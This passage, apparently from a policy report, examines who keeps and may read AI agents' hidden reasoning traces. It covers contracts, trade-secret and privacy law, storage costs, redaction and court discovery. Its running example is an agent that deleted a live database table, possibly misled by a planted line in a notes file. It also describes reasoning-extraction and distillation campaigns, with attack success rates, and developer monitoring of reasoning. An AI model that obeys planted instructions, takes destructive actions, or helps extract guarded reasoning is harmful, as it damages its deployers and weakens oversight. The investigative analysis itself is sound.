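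If the retailer's run had gaps as large as the worst in AISI's tests, 12 of its 60 steps would have a summary. If the gaps fell at random, the chance that all three crucial steps (12, 31 and 58) had summaries would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The chance that none of them did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The gaps may well not be random, and a deployer would want to know whether they are more common at the steps that matter.

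A missing summary can also mean that there was no reasoning to summarise, since Astra's trace is sometimes empty. The retailer can check this from the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports for each response. A count of 3,000 beside an empty summary means that the model reasoned but the retailer didn't get a summary, while a count of zero means that there was no trace to summarise.

With Claude, the presence of a reasoning block is a rougher indication of whether the model reasoned. A model with adaptive thinking produces no block when it skips reasoning, so an empty block normally means that encrypted text exists. On several recent models, that text may be only a progress update. A Gemini signature is less informative, because Google attaches one even after minimal reasoning. Token counts take almost no storage, so a deployer should record them.

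### How long the developer keeps its copy

The developer has the raw trace in readable form at least while it serves the model. How long it keeps a copy afterwards depends mostly on the contract. In mid-2025 the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI allowed them to keep customers' inputs and outputs for about 30 days, and Google's terms for Gemini allowed 55, with exceptions for suspected abuse and legal demands. These terms may have changed. They covered inputs and outputs in general, so hidden reasoning may not follow the same schedule. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives no separate period for it.

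Some customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer doesn't store their content after answering a request. OpenAI then has no saved conversation for the agent to continue from, so the deployer's software has to request the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back at every step. These encrypted blocks may be the only lasting copy of the reasoning, which may be lost if the software discards them when the run ends.

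A deployer that self-hosts an open-weight model decides how long to keep the raw reasoning traces. The retailer could keep the trace of every run for a year, or save only the traces of runs in which the agent deleted something.

A deployer of a closed model has no clear way to get the raw trace after an incident. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe one. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed full reasoning "in rare cases" to contact the sales team, and AWS referred its customers to their account teams. It is unclear whether this offer extends to Anthropic's current models, for which no display setting returns the raw trace. Such an agreement would be most useful if made before an incident, because access to future reasoning doesn't by itself recover reasoning from a past run.

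Recovering an old trace should be technically possible if the retailer has kept the encrypted blocks and the developer has kept the key. Anthropic's server already decrypts such blocks whenever a customer sends them back in a conversation. Decrypting them for an investigation would require Anthropic's consent. METR got raw traces after the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry into its own tests, but a customer that has lost a database table can't expect the same treatment.

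The developer may also have checked the retailer's run already. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers for signs of misalignment, using a system based on its internal one, which checks complete records, including the reasoning. The retailer should ask whether there was an alert at step 58, because an alert could be informative even if OpenAI refused to release the trace.

### What the retailer could still test

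If the retailer used a recent Claude model, asked for summaries and saved every encrypted block, the summaries might reveal the planted line or the score, but they would probably not distinguish a misreading from a mistaken belief about the backup. If the retailer had kept the default setting, it would have no direct evidence from the reasoning for any of these four explanations.

The retailer could still test all four by rerunning the agent, but encryption limits where the reruns can start. Several recent Claude models check that the conversation before each reasoning block hasn't changed. If the retailer removes the planted line from the result at step 12, every later block fails the check, and the server may reject the request. So the retailer can't resume at step 57 with the line removed and the agent's reasoning intact, which Anthropic could do when it edited the transcripts of its own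 incidents.

The retailer can go back to step 12, change the notes file and let the agent write new reasoning from there. The earlier blocks remain valid because nothing before them has changed. To test for a misreading, the retailer would have to reword the original instruction, which comes before every block, so each rerun would start from the beginning. A hundred full runs with each wording would produce about 8 million reasoning tokens, which the retailer would have to pay for.

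The encrypted blocks also let the retailer question the agent. Adding a question to the end of the conversation leaves everything before it unchanged, so the blocks should pass the check. Recent Claude models also keep reasoning from earlier turns in their context by default. The retailer could ask which files had affected the decision to delete the table, and the model would answer with its original reasoning in its context, even though the retailer couldn't see it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the earlier reasoning may drop out of the context when a new user message arrives, so the model's answer could be a reconstruction of its reasons.

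The retailer would have to word the question carefully, because several recent Claude models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning. Anthropic's system labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". If the model does answer, the retailer can compare the answer with the action log, but only Anthropic could check it against the reasoning trace.

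## The claim that reasoning traces are proprietary

The developer could refuse to give the retailer the raw trace, or even to check the agent's answer against it. Developers justify refusing by saying that traces are valuable property and that releasing them would help others copy the model without its safeguards. The strength of these reasons depends on whether the developer is refusing to publish its traces, to give a customer the traces of the customer's own agent, or to let an investigator read a trace after an incident.

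### Why developers guard the text

OpenAI calls the raw trace "protected reasoning", which its September 2026 post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the model's "internal record for working through a task". Teaching a model to reason well is expensive, and another model can learn from the reasoning written out in the trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. The Frontier Model Forum says the student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can get.

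The safety argument is that a copy may gain a model's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, gives the example of a model that helps defenders find flaws in software. A second model trained on many of its harmless answers may learn skills that also help attackers, and nothing obliges its owner to add refusals or filters. But a model copied from visible answers would lack safeguards too, so the strength of this argument for hiding the reasoning depends on how much the reasoning adds to what a copy can learn from the answers.

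Some people evidently want reasoning traces enough to try to extract them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw attempts to extract reasoning begin on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests that fit a suspicious pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or got into a database. OpenAI linked a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but wasn't sure that all the operators were part of the same group.

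Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate, so its account shows that there was an attempt but not how much reasoning anyone obtained. Tom's Hardware describes a September report in which Anthropic goes further and says Moonshot recovered full reasoning traces from Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 customer requests within ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

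IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic has detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three of the labs and more than 16 million exchanges. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. A newer allegation, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs, comes largely from anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data to support it. I find it easy to believe that there were large campaigns, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe them in detail, but I am much less certain how the copied material affected any particular model.

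### What a student learns from exact traces

OpenAI's November post describes an experiment on how much the reasoning adds. A teacher model worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two students on its work, both from the same pretrained model. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a user normally sees.

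The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a student to predict the teacher's text. For a task x and a text of N tokens y₁ … y_N, training in its usual form lowers

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the task and the tokens before it. The students then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation.

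After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish report, says that after further training this student stayed ahead only when it could use the most computation OpenAI tested, and that the other student did better with less computation. Other accounts make the result sound stronger. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", meaning more computation for answering, and O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an advantage without mentioning budgets.

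*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* offers a possible explanation. It argues that reinforcement learning does more to improve a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, while distillation more efficiently widens the range of problems the model can solve in several attempts.

Suppose one student can solve 50 out of 100 problems, with a 90 per cent chance on each attempt, and another can solve 80 of them, with a 40 per cent chance. With one attempt per problem, the first student solves 45 on average and the second solves 32. With ten attempts, the first still can't solve more than 50, while the second solves almost 80 on average.

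The difference comes from what each kind of training penalises. The loss above becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student must give some probability to every approach the teacher uses. Under reinforcement learning, the student can settle on one approach that works and drop the others.

If this is what happened in OpenAI's study, the result at the highest budget matters more than its narrowness suggests, because an attacker who can easily check whether an exploit works can make many attempts. But OpenAI's budgets may have allowed longer reasoning instead of more attempts. A simpler explanation is that a student model that imitates long traces may need a large budget to reason at length, while one that imitates summaries learns to be brief.

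OpenAI ran the study and has an interest in its outcome. Neither OKdiario nor Asianet Newsable gives the size of the gaps. OpenAI is fairly cautious, saying the results suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. That supports keeping large collections of traces away from rivals, but the experiment didn't measure what a rival could learn from a single trace about a database cleanup.

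### How much the hiding prevents

Withholding the raw trace achieves little if people can extract it anyway. OpenAI tested this with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. The results combine OpenAI's figures for six attacking models:

| Reasoning the attackers tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
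|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are internal tests, and outsiders may find methods that OpenAI's attackers didn't. Even so, the fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent is large, and OKdiario reports that OpenAI is bringing some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Under Astra's original safeguards, a dishonest customer with the right tools had a fair chance of getting text that an honest customer could not get by asking. Now that extraction seems to succeed so rarely, a trace that the developer shares voluntarily would add proportionally more to what rivals can obtain.

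Some of the new protections also obstruct investigations. GPT-6.2 ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If the retailer edited an earlier message to remove the planted line, OpenAI's system would discard all the reasoning after that message, so the retailer would face much the same limit on reruns as with recent Claude models. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's classifiers also scan tool-call arguments for leaked reasoning. A deployer that asks its agent to write a short reason into every tool call, to replace the missing trace, would have to check that the classifiers let those reasons through.

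Hiding the reasoning leaves the answers, summaries and tool calls open to copying. In OpenAI's own experiment, the student trained on this visible material did better after reinforcement learning at every budget below the highest. A copier can also train another model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from answers and summaries. Blocking access to one developer's reasoning may also send copiers to another developer. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic credits its new safeguards with cutting the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent, but also cites unnamed sources who say the restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI.

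The industry objects to distillation without permission, not to distillation itself. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it a standard technique, though it describes distilling closed models as a grey area. By its account, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come in large part from distilling Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. The objection therefore doesn't cover traces that a developer chooses to release on agreed terms.

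### Whether a trace is a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act in the United States and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, set similar tests for a trade secret. Information qualifies if people in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out, if it has economic value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. No court appears to have decided whether a model's reasoning trace qualifies.

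A large collection of raw traces from a frontier model would probably qualify as a trade secret. Rivals work hard to get such text, and encryption and classifiers are the kind of protective steps that courts look for. The 54 per cent success rate need not defeat the claim, because the steps only have to be reasonable, not perfect. A developer that knew of a way to get at its model's reasoning and did nothing to block it would have a weaker case.

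The retailer wants only one trace, though, and a collection of traces may be protected even if a single trace is not. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that a database of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could request individual quotes on a website, and that copying millions of quotes with a bot could be misappropriation. The retailer's 40,000 tokens about temporary tables and a backup might be worth almost nothing to a competitor. A developer could reply that even a dull trace reveals something about how its model plans, but it would have to show why that has economic value.

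The developer has no claim to some parts of the trace. For example, the agent may have copied table names and customers' orders into its reasoning. The retailer supplied that information, and some of it may be the retailer's secret.

Developers have also released traces when it suited them, as OpenAI did with o1 and Anthropic with Mythos 5. This makes it harder to argue that releasing any single trace would do serious damage, though publishing one trace doesn't give up the secrecy of the rest.

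Trade-secret law mainly restrains people who acquire, use or disclose a secret improperly. US law doesn't count reverse engineering as improper in itself, and EU law allows people to study a product they hold lawfully unless a valid duty restricts them. Contract terms therefore matter, and Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema”*, a Romanian report, says OpenAI's terms prohibit reverse engineering and unauthorised extraction. Using false identities could also count against a copier, because US law lists misrepresentation among improper means.

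IBTimes UK describes the current allegations as mainly about breaches of service agreements, and no court has ruled on them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, thinks existing US laws are unlikely to be enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns. That may be a reason for stronger laws against copiers, but it has little bearing on a retailer that wants to know why it lost its orders.

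### Whether the customer already owns the text

A customer's claim to the reasoning depends mostly on its contract. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to the customer whatever rights the developer had in the model's output. Both companies also bill reasoning tokens as output tokens. The retailer could argue that the reasoning is output it has paid for, and that the contract therefore gives it the text.

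The argument has some force, but the wording of the terms favors the developers. OpenAI's terms described output as what the customer receives from the service, and Anthropic's referred to the responses the service generates. A customer never receives the raw trace in readable form, and "response" more naturally means the answer than the reasoning behind it. Billing for tokens can also be a way to charge for computation, much as a translator may charge for hours of drafting without promising to hand over the drafts. But courts in many countries tend to interpret ambiguous clauses against the party that wrote them, so the retailer could still win.

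Encrypted reasoning complicates the question because the customer does receive it, but can't read it. If a court decided that the encrypted block counted as output, the retailer would own whatever rights existed in the text. But the assignment of those rights wouldn't include a promise to decrypt the text, so the retailer would need a separate right to a readable copy.

A developer could keep some control over its model's reasoning even if the reasoning were classified as output. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI's Services Agreement generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models. That restriction would then cover the reasoning too. A rival might break the contract, but that risk already exists. Classifying the reasoning as output would, however, make a trade-secret claim awkward, since the developer would have assigned away its own rights.

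A large deployer can avoid this dispute by negotiating a clause that states when the developer must release the agent's reasoning. A retailer on standard terms has a weak contractual claim to the trace, even if it badly needs it.

### What secrecy means before a court or regulator

A court can accept that a trace is secret and still order the developer to produce it. The US Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege in litigation. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can require disclosure and limit who sees the material. The federal court for Northern California has a model order for cases involving source code, which allows the other side's experts to inspect the code on a secured computer without internet access. A developer would struggle to explain why one reasoning trace needs more protection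 than source code receives under that order.

Disclosing a trade secret in confidence doesn't normally destroy it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. An investigator under a confidentiality order has such a duty. The EU directive lets judges in trade-secret cases limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

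The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it reached that result. EU data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet objected that the information was a trade secret.

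The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

If the company believed that the necessary information included trade secrets, it had to give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much she could see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because the authority or court must weigh those interests case by case.

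The retailer could not use this judgment to get its trace, because the judgment concerns the rights of individuals affected by automated decisions, and the deleted table harmed a company. It would become relevant if the same agent automatically refused a shopper credit and she asked why. The retailer would then probably have to explain the decision, even though the developer might hold the only readable reasoning. Data-protection authorities can demand information from companies that process data on another's behalf, so they might be able to demand it from the developer too.

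Even in that case, 30,000 words of raw reasoning would be a poor explanation for a shopper, and the text might not reflect the principles the agent applied. The court's suggestion about different data is close to the reruns described earlier, which would mean changing only her income and seeing whether the agent still refuses. The court's procedure does carry over to an investigation. A company that claims a secret has to show it to an authority, which then decides how far the claim justifies keeping it from someone else.

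### Refusing the public, customers and investigators

Developers have good reason not to publish raw traces in bulk. Publication would give every rival a free training set and permanently end the traces' secrecy, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that the traces could help a student model trained with a lot of compute. If developers withhold the traces, outside researchers can't use them to check how newer models reason, but developers can meet some of that need by releasing selected transcripts.

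The risk of giving reasoning traces to customers depends largely on scale. If a developer returned raw reasoning to every account by default, a rival could collect it through ordinary-looking accounts, so the effect would be close to publication. Releasing one trace to an identified company, after a documented loss and under a confidentiality agreement, carries much less risk. A rival might stage incidents to get traces, but the developer could cap the number of releases and examine each request. The retailer would also be asking for material about its own systems, from a run it paid for.

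O'Shei objects that users also need the reasoning while their agents are working. He says it is often the first indicator that an autonomous process is going astray, and argues that a bad process will run longer if customers can't see the reasoning. The earlier monitoring results give him some support, although they also show that reasoning can mislead a monitor. OpenAI relies on the same text for its own supervision. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployments.

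A developer could reasonably answer that it monitors the raw reasoning so that its customers don't have to. But the developer chooses which problems to monitor for, and its monitors may lack information about which of the retailer's tables are live. The developer also has a stake in whether its training or the retailer's instruction is blamed, so a summary of the trace from the developer alone would not settle that dispute. Someone independent should read the full text, and a confidential-access scheme could allow this without giving the retailer a copy.

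Commercial secrecy is weakest as a reason to deny an investigator all access to reasoning traces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown raw reasoning to outsiders, so in practice they claim a right to set the conditions of access. Some conditions, such as a ban on using the traces for training, are easy to justify, but others can affect what the investigator can find.

For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI had access to the text but could not freely choose which models to process it with. Exame gives no reason for the request. A plausible one is that using another company's model would put OpenAI's reasoning traces on a competitor's servers, which is a fair concern given how hard rivals have tried to get them.

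AISI objected that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Shared blind spots between related models could explain why the evaluations were less effective.

Such a restriction would also make results harder to compare across developers. Suppose AISI used an OpenAI model to read OpenAI's traces and an Anthropic model to read Anthropic's, and found violations in 10 per cent of one set and 20 per cent of the other. The agents might behave differently, or one reader might flag violations more readily. To find out which, AISI would need to have the same model read both sets, which it could not do if every developer imposed the restriction.

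AISI could address the leak without this drawback. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no competitor received the text, though that model might interpret traces less accurately than the best closed ones. It could also use another developer's model under an agreement that forbids storage and training. For especially sensitive traces, OpenAI could ask AISI to use the open-weight model alongside an OpenAI model, and AISI's staff could read the passages where the two models' results differed.

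## What keeping reasoning costs in storage, privacy and litigation

Whoever holds the traces, whether the retailer, the developer or an investigator, has to store them, protect the personal data in them and hand them over if a court orders it. Storage usually costs the least.

### The storage sum

A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so the 40,000 reasoning tokens from the retailer's run take 160 kilobytes, and a million such runs take 160 gigabytes. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists the standard 2026 rate for S3, Amazon's storage service, as $0.023 per gigabyte per month. At that rate, a year's storage comes to:

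160 GB × $0.023 × 12 = $44.16

Generating reasoning costs far more than storing it. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the reasoning costs 40 cents for one run and $400,000 for a million runs. Storing it for a year adds about 0.01 per cent to that cost. If the model cost a tenth as much, storage would add about 0.1 per cent.

Records from real work are also small. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 sessions that one developer ran with a coding agent over about five months. The complete transcripts took up 76 megabytes. They conclude that, at this scale, overhead is no argument against keeping a durable history. Their condensed record took up 15 megabytes, but it leaves out all content, so it is closer to an action log than to a reasoning trace.

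### What raises the bill

The bill depends more on how a deployer stores the reasoning than on how much the agent writes. The table gives the cost of a million of the retailer's runs:

| How the retailer keeps the reasoning | Size | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in plain storage | 160 GB | $44 |
| Three copies | 480 GB | $132 |
| Every request saved in full | 4.9 TB | About $1,350 |
| One copy on a searchable platform that charges 100 times as much | 160 GB | About $4,400 |

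The third row can easily happen by accident. The retailer's software sends the earlier reasoning back to the model at every step, so over 60 steps, a logging tool that saves each request in full will save the reasoning from step 1 sixty times. If the steps are of equal length, this multiplies the volume by about 30. The tool can avoid this by saving only what is new at each step.

Splitting the record into many small files also costs money. Amazon's cheapest archive charges about a tenth of a cent per gigabyte per month, but it also bills for an extra 40 kilobytes of data per archived file, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. A year in the archive would cost the retailer less than $5 with one file per run, but about $157 with one file per step. That is more than plain storage would cost, because the extra data would be many times larger than the reasoning itself.

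The 100-fold markup in the last row is an assumption, but companies find searchable logs expensive. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* describes a 2026 survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86 per cent of their logs. Spending on logging tools averaged nearly $2.5 million a year per enterprise, and two thirds of respondents said the cost had outgrown the value. Dynatrace, which paid for the survey, sells monitoring software and had an interest in showing that existing tools cost too much. The figures cover logs of every kind, and reasoning traces may be a small part of them.

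Reading the traces costs more than storing them. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need two hours to read a 30,000-word trace and two million hours to read a million of them. A model could read the million traces once for about $80,000, assuming a price of $2 per million input tokens. Live monitoring incurs that cost even if nobody keeps the text, while an investigator can leave most stored traces unread until something goes wrong.

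Storage becomes a serious objection at roughly a million runs a day, if the deployer keeps everything on an expensive platform. At that volume, a year's reasoning would take up 58 terabytes. Plain storage would cost about $16,000 a year, but the platform would cost $1.6 million, well over half of the average logging budget in the Dynatrace survey. Generating the reasoning would cost about $146 million, so even the platform would add only about 1 per cent to that cost. For a deployer that runs an open-weight model at a tenth of the price, the platform would add about 11 per cent.

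A deployer that wants to save money should therefore move old traces to plain storage before deleting any. It should be especially wary of truncating long records. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, the six transcripts larger than 2 mebibytes (about 2.1 megabytes) held nearly half of the data. A size limit would have saved space mainly by removing parts of the longest sessions, where an investigator may have the most to reconstruct.

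### Personal data and secrets in the trace

Reasoning models tend to repeat the information they are working with, even when instructed not to. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Leaky Thoughts* with 20 invented people, each with 26 pieces of personal information such as age and health conditions. The models had to decide whether to share each piece in each of 8 situations, such as booking a restaurant table, which made 4,160 prompts.

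The prompts told the models to replace personal data in their reasoning with placeholders such as "<name>". Most of the reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of traces or fewer, and even DeepSeek-R1 used one in only 5 per cent. Between 19 and 78 per cent of traces, depending on the model, contained real values from the profile. The researchers examined 100 traces with leaks and found that in most of them, the model was asked for a detail such as the user's age and wrote it down before deciding whether to share it.

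When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces containing personal data rose by about 12 percentage points, although the answers disclosed less of it. Longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so a deployer that raises the reasoning effort to get better evidence will probably also store more personal data.

More recent tests have found the same problem. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three invented people and told them to share each person's data only with that person. One of the three then asked for another's data. Among the models that could reason before answering, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies revealed protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the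 reasoning made no significant difference for any model. One small model repeated protected records in up to 32 per cent of replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) reports that average leakage across six model families rose from 52.3 to 86.3 per cent when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt was designed to extract the information, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker could obtain than of what an ordinary trace contains.

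These studies count personal data in the trace, but a deployer that already keeps an action log needs to know how much the trace adds. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It tested whether agents that used several tools would combine scattered pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. Out of 4,000 results, 2,855 leaked the conclusion in both the trace and the final answer, 440 only in the trace and 402 only in the answer. The answers alone therefore exposed the conclusion in 81 per cent of cases, and keeping the traces as well would have exposed it in a further 11 per cent.

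The retailer's log of tool results already contains customers' names and orders, so deleting the reasoning would not make its records anonymous. But the reasoning can add conclusions that appear nowhere else. If a customer orders prenatal vitamins and the agent writes that she is probably pregnant, the retailer now holds a guess about her health.

Traces can also expose passwords and access keys. Khan and K S found 1,326 records with strings that looked like credentials, across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 208 were high-confidence matches, and they came from five distinct keys. Nearly half of the 1,326 records were tool arguments, which an action log that includes contents would also keep. Most of the rest were the agent's own messages. Anyone who obtained such a record could use a key that still worked, so the safest fix is to replace the key as well as clean the log.

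### What European privacy law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't prohibit keeping reasoning traces, but it requires a company that decides how and why to use personal data to justify what it keeps and for how long. In the example, that company is normally the retailer, and the developer processes the data on its behalf.

Under data minimisation, the retailer may keep personal data only if it is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Finding out why an agent caused damage is a reasonable purpose, and the action log alone often doesn't show the reason. But the retailer should be able to explain why it needs customers' real names in the trace, because an investigator can usually work out why the agent deleted a table without knowing who had ordered what.

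Under the principle of storage limitation, the retailer may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. That traces might be useful one day is a poor reason to keep them all indefinitely. The retailer could more easily defend a retention period based on how long its incidents usually take to discover, though other laws may set a minimum.

Customers can also ask a company for a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, an agent's remark that a customer seems to be abusing the refund policy would probably be that customer's personal data, even if the remark is wrong. In a 2023 case about a credit agency (C-487/21), the court held that people must get a faithful and intelligible copy of their data, which can include extracts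 from documents where these are essential. A customer would therefore be more likely to get the passages about her than the full 30,000 words, and the retailer would have to protect any other customers named in those passages.

To answer such a request, the retailer has to find the passages, which it can't do without the developer's help if the reasoning is encrypted. It can't search the blocks for a customer's name, correct a false remark or remove one person's data. If it has to erase that data, it may have to delete the whole block, along with everything the block could have shown about the agent. The retailer might argue that text it can't read isn't personal data in its hands, but that is risky when the developer can decrypt the text and works on the retailer's behalf.

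### What redaction takes out of the evidence

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists logging personal data and credentials in reasoning traces among the practices to avoid. AWS recommends removing them before the log is stored, because otherwise every later use of the log raises a data-protection problem. However, anything removed by mistake can't be recovered, because nobody has kept the original.

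In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can hinder an investigation. They built three workflows with invented customers and introduced faults, such as an agent fetching the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program read different versions of the trace and proposed a repair, and the researchers reran the workflow to see whether the output was correct. A second program tried to identify the customer in the request.

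| Version of the trace | Faulty runs with correct output after repair (of 210) | Runs that exposed the customer's identity (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 240 |
| Known patterns, such as email addresses, replaced by placeholders | 140 | 163 |
| Identity fields deleted | 140 | 226 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Ordinary redaction did badly on both counts. In one run, the agent returned 16 records belonging to customer B instead of 64 belonging to customer A. Redaction had replaced both names with the same placeholder, so the diagnostic program couldn't tell that the records belonged to the wrong person. Redaction also left an encoded copy of customer A's email address in a notification, where the second program found it.

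Consistent pseudonyms solve the first problem by giving each customer the same invented label throughout a run. The investigator can see that the agent asked for CUSTOMER_1 and received CUSTOMER_2 without learning who either is. With these pseudonyms, an independently written diagnostic program repaired all 42 faults in its own test, compared with 28 after ordinary redaction.

The zero in the last row needs some caution, because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonyms to cover the same identity formats that the second program searched for. Despite the pseudonyms, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs under every version of the trace. When the researchers removed selected counts from another version, which reported only whether the records matched the request, the attack failed and the original diagnostic program's repairs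 still worked.

Free-flowing reasoning is probably harder to clean than these traces, which were mostly structured records and tool calls. Otroshi Shahreza notes that models often reasoned in English about records in German, French or Italian, and sometimes translated the data. A tool that searches for the German name of an illness would miss the English one. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of detector and found that none was best for every model.

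In the case of the deleted table, the explanation for the agent's mistake depends on two tables having the same name. If the redaction tool replaced every table name with "[REMOVED]", the sentence "orders_live also appears in the backup" would no longer show which name the tables shared. With consistent labels, the investigator could still read "TABLE_7 also appears in the backup" and check it against the listing at step 31, provided the tool used the same labels there.

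Redacting reasoning after a step has finished doesn't have to affect the agent's work, as long as the software changes only the stored copy. Green and colleagues instead replaced personal data in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer. The models' usefulness fell by about 8 percentage points on average, while the privacy of their answers improved by only about 3. The retailer should therefore leave the working copy unchanged until the run ends. It can't redact an encrypted block, so redaction is an option mainly for summaries and for raw traces from models it runs itself.

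### When a court asks for the records

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial through a process called discovery. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that courts generally treat prompts, outputs and conversation logs like any other electronic record. A company must produce records in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include data on someone else's server if the company can retrieve it.

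That wording would easily cover summaries and raw traces in the retailer's storage. It is less clear whether it covers encrypted reasoning, because the retailer has the encrypted block but can't produce readable text from it. The other side could demand the block from the retailer and then seek the readable version from the developer, who might respond with the trade-secret claim.

In the New York Times case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. Katten reports that the district judge upheld the order despite OpenAI's objection that it would have to keep billions of conversations.

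Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes a later agreement, approved in October, that ended the order's general duty to keep logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for privacy reasons. A company can therefore negotiate limits on such an order, but OpenAI could not follow its own deletion schedule for several months.

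The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had offered that many, then proposed to produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order already restricted what the other side could do with the material.

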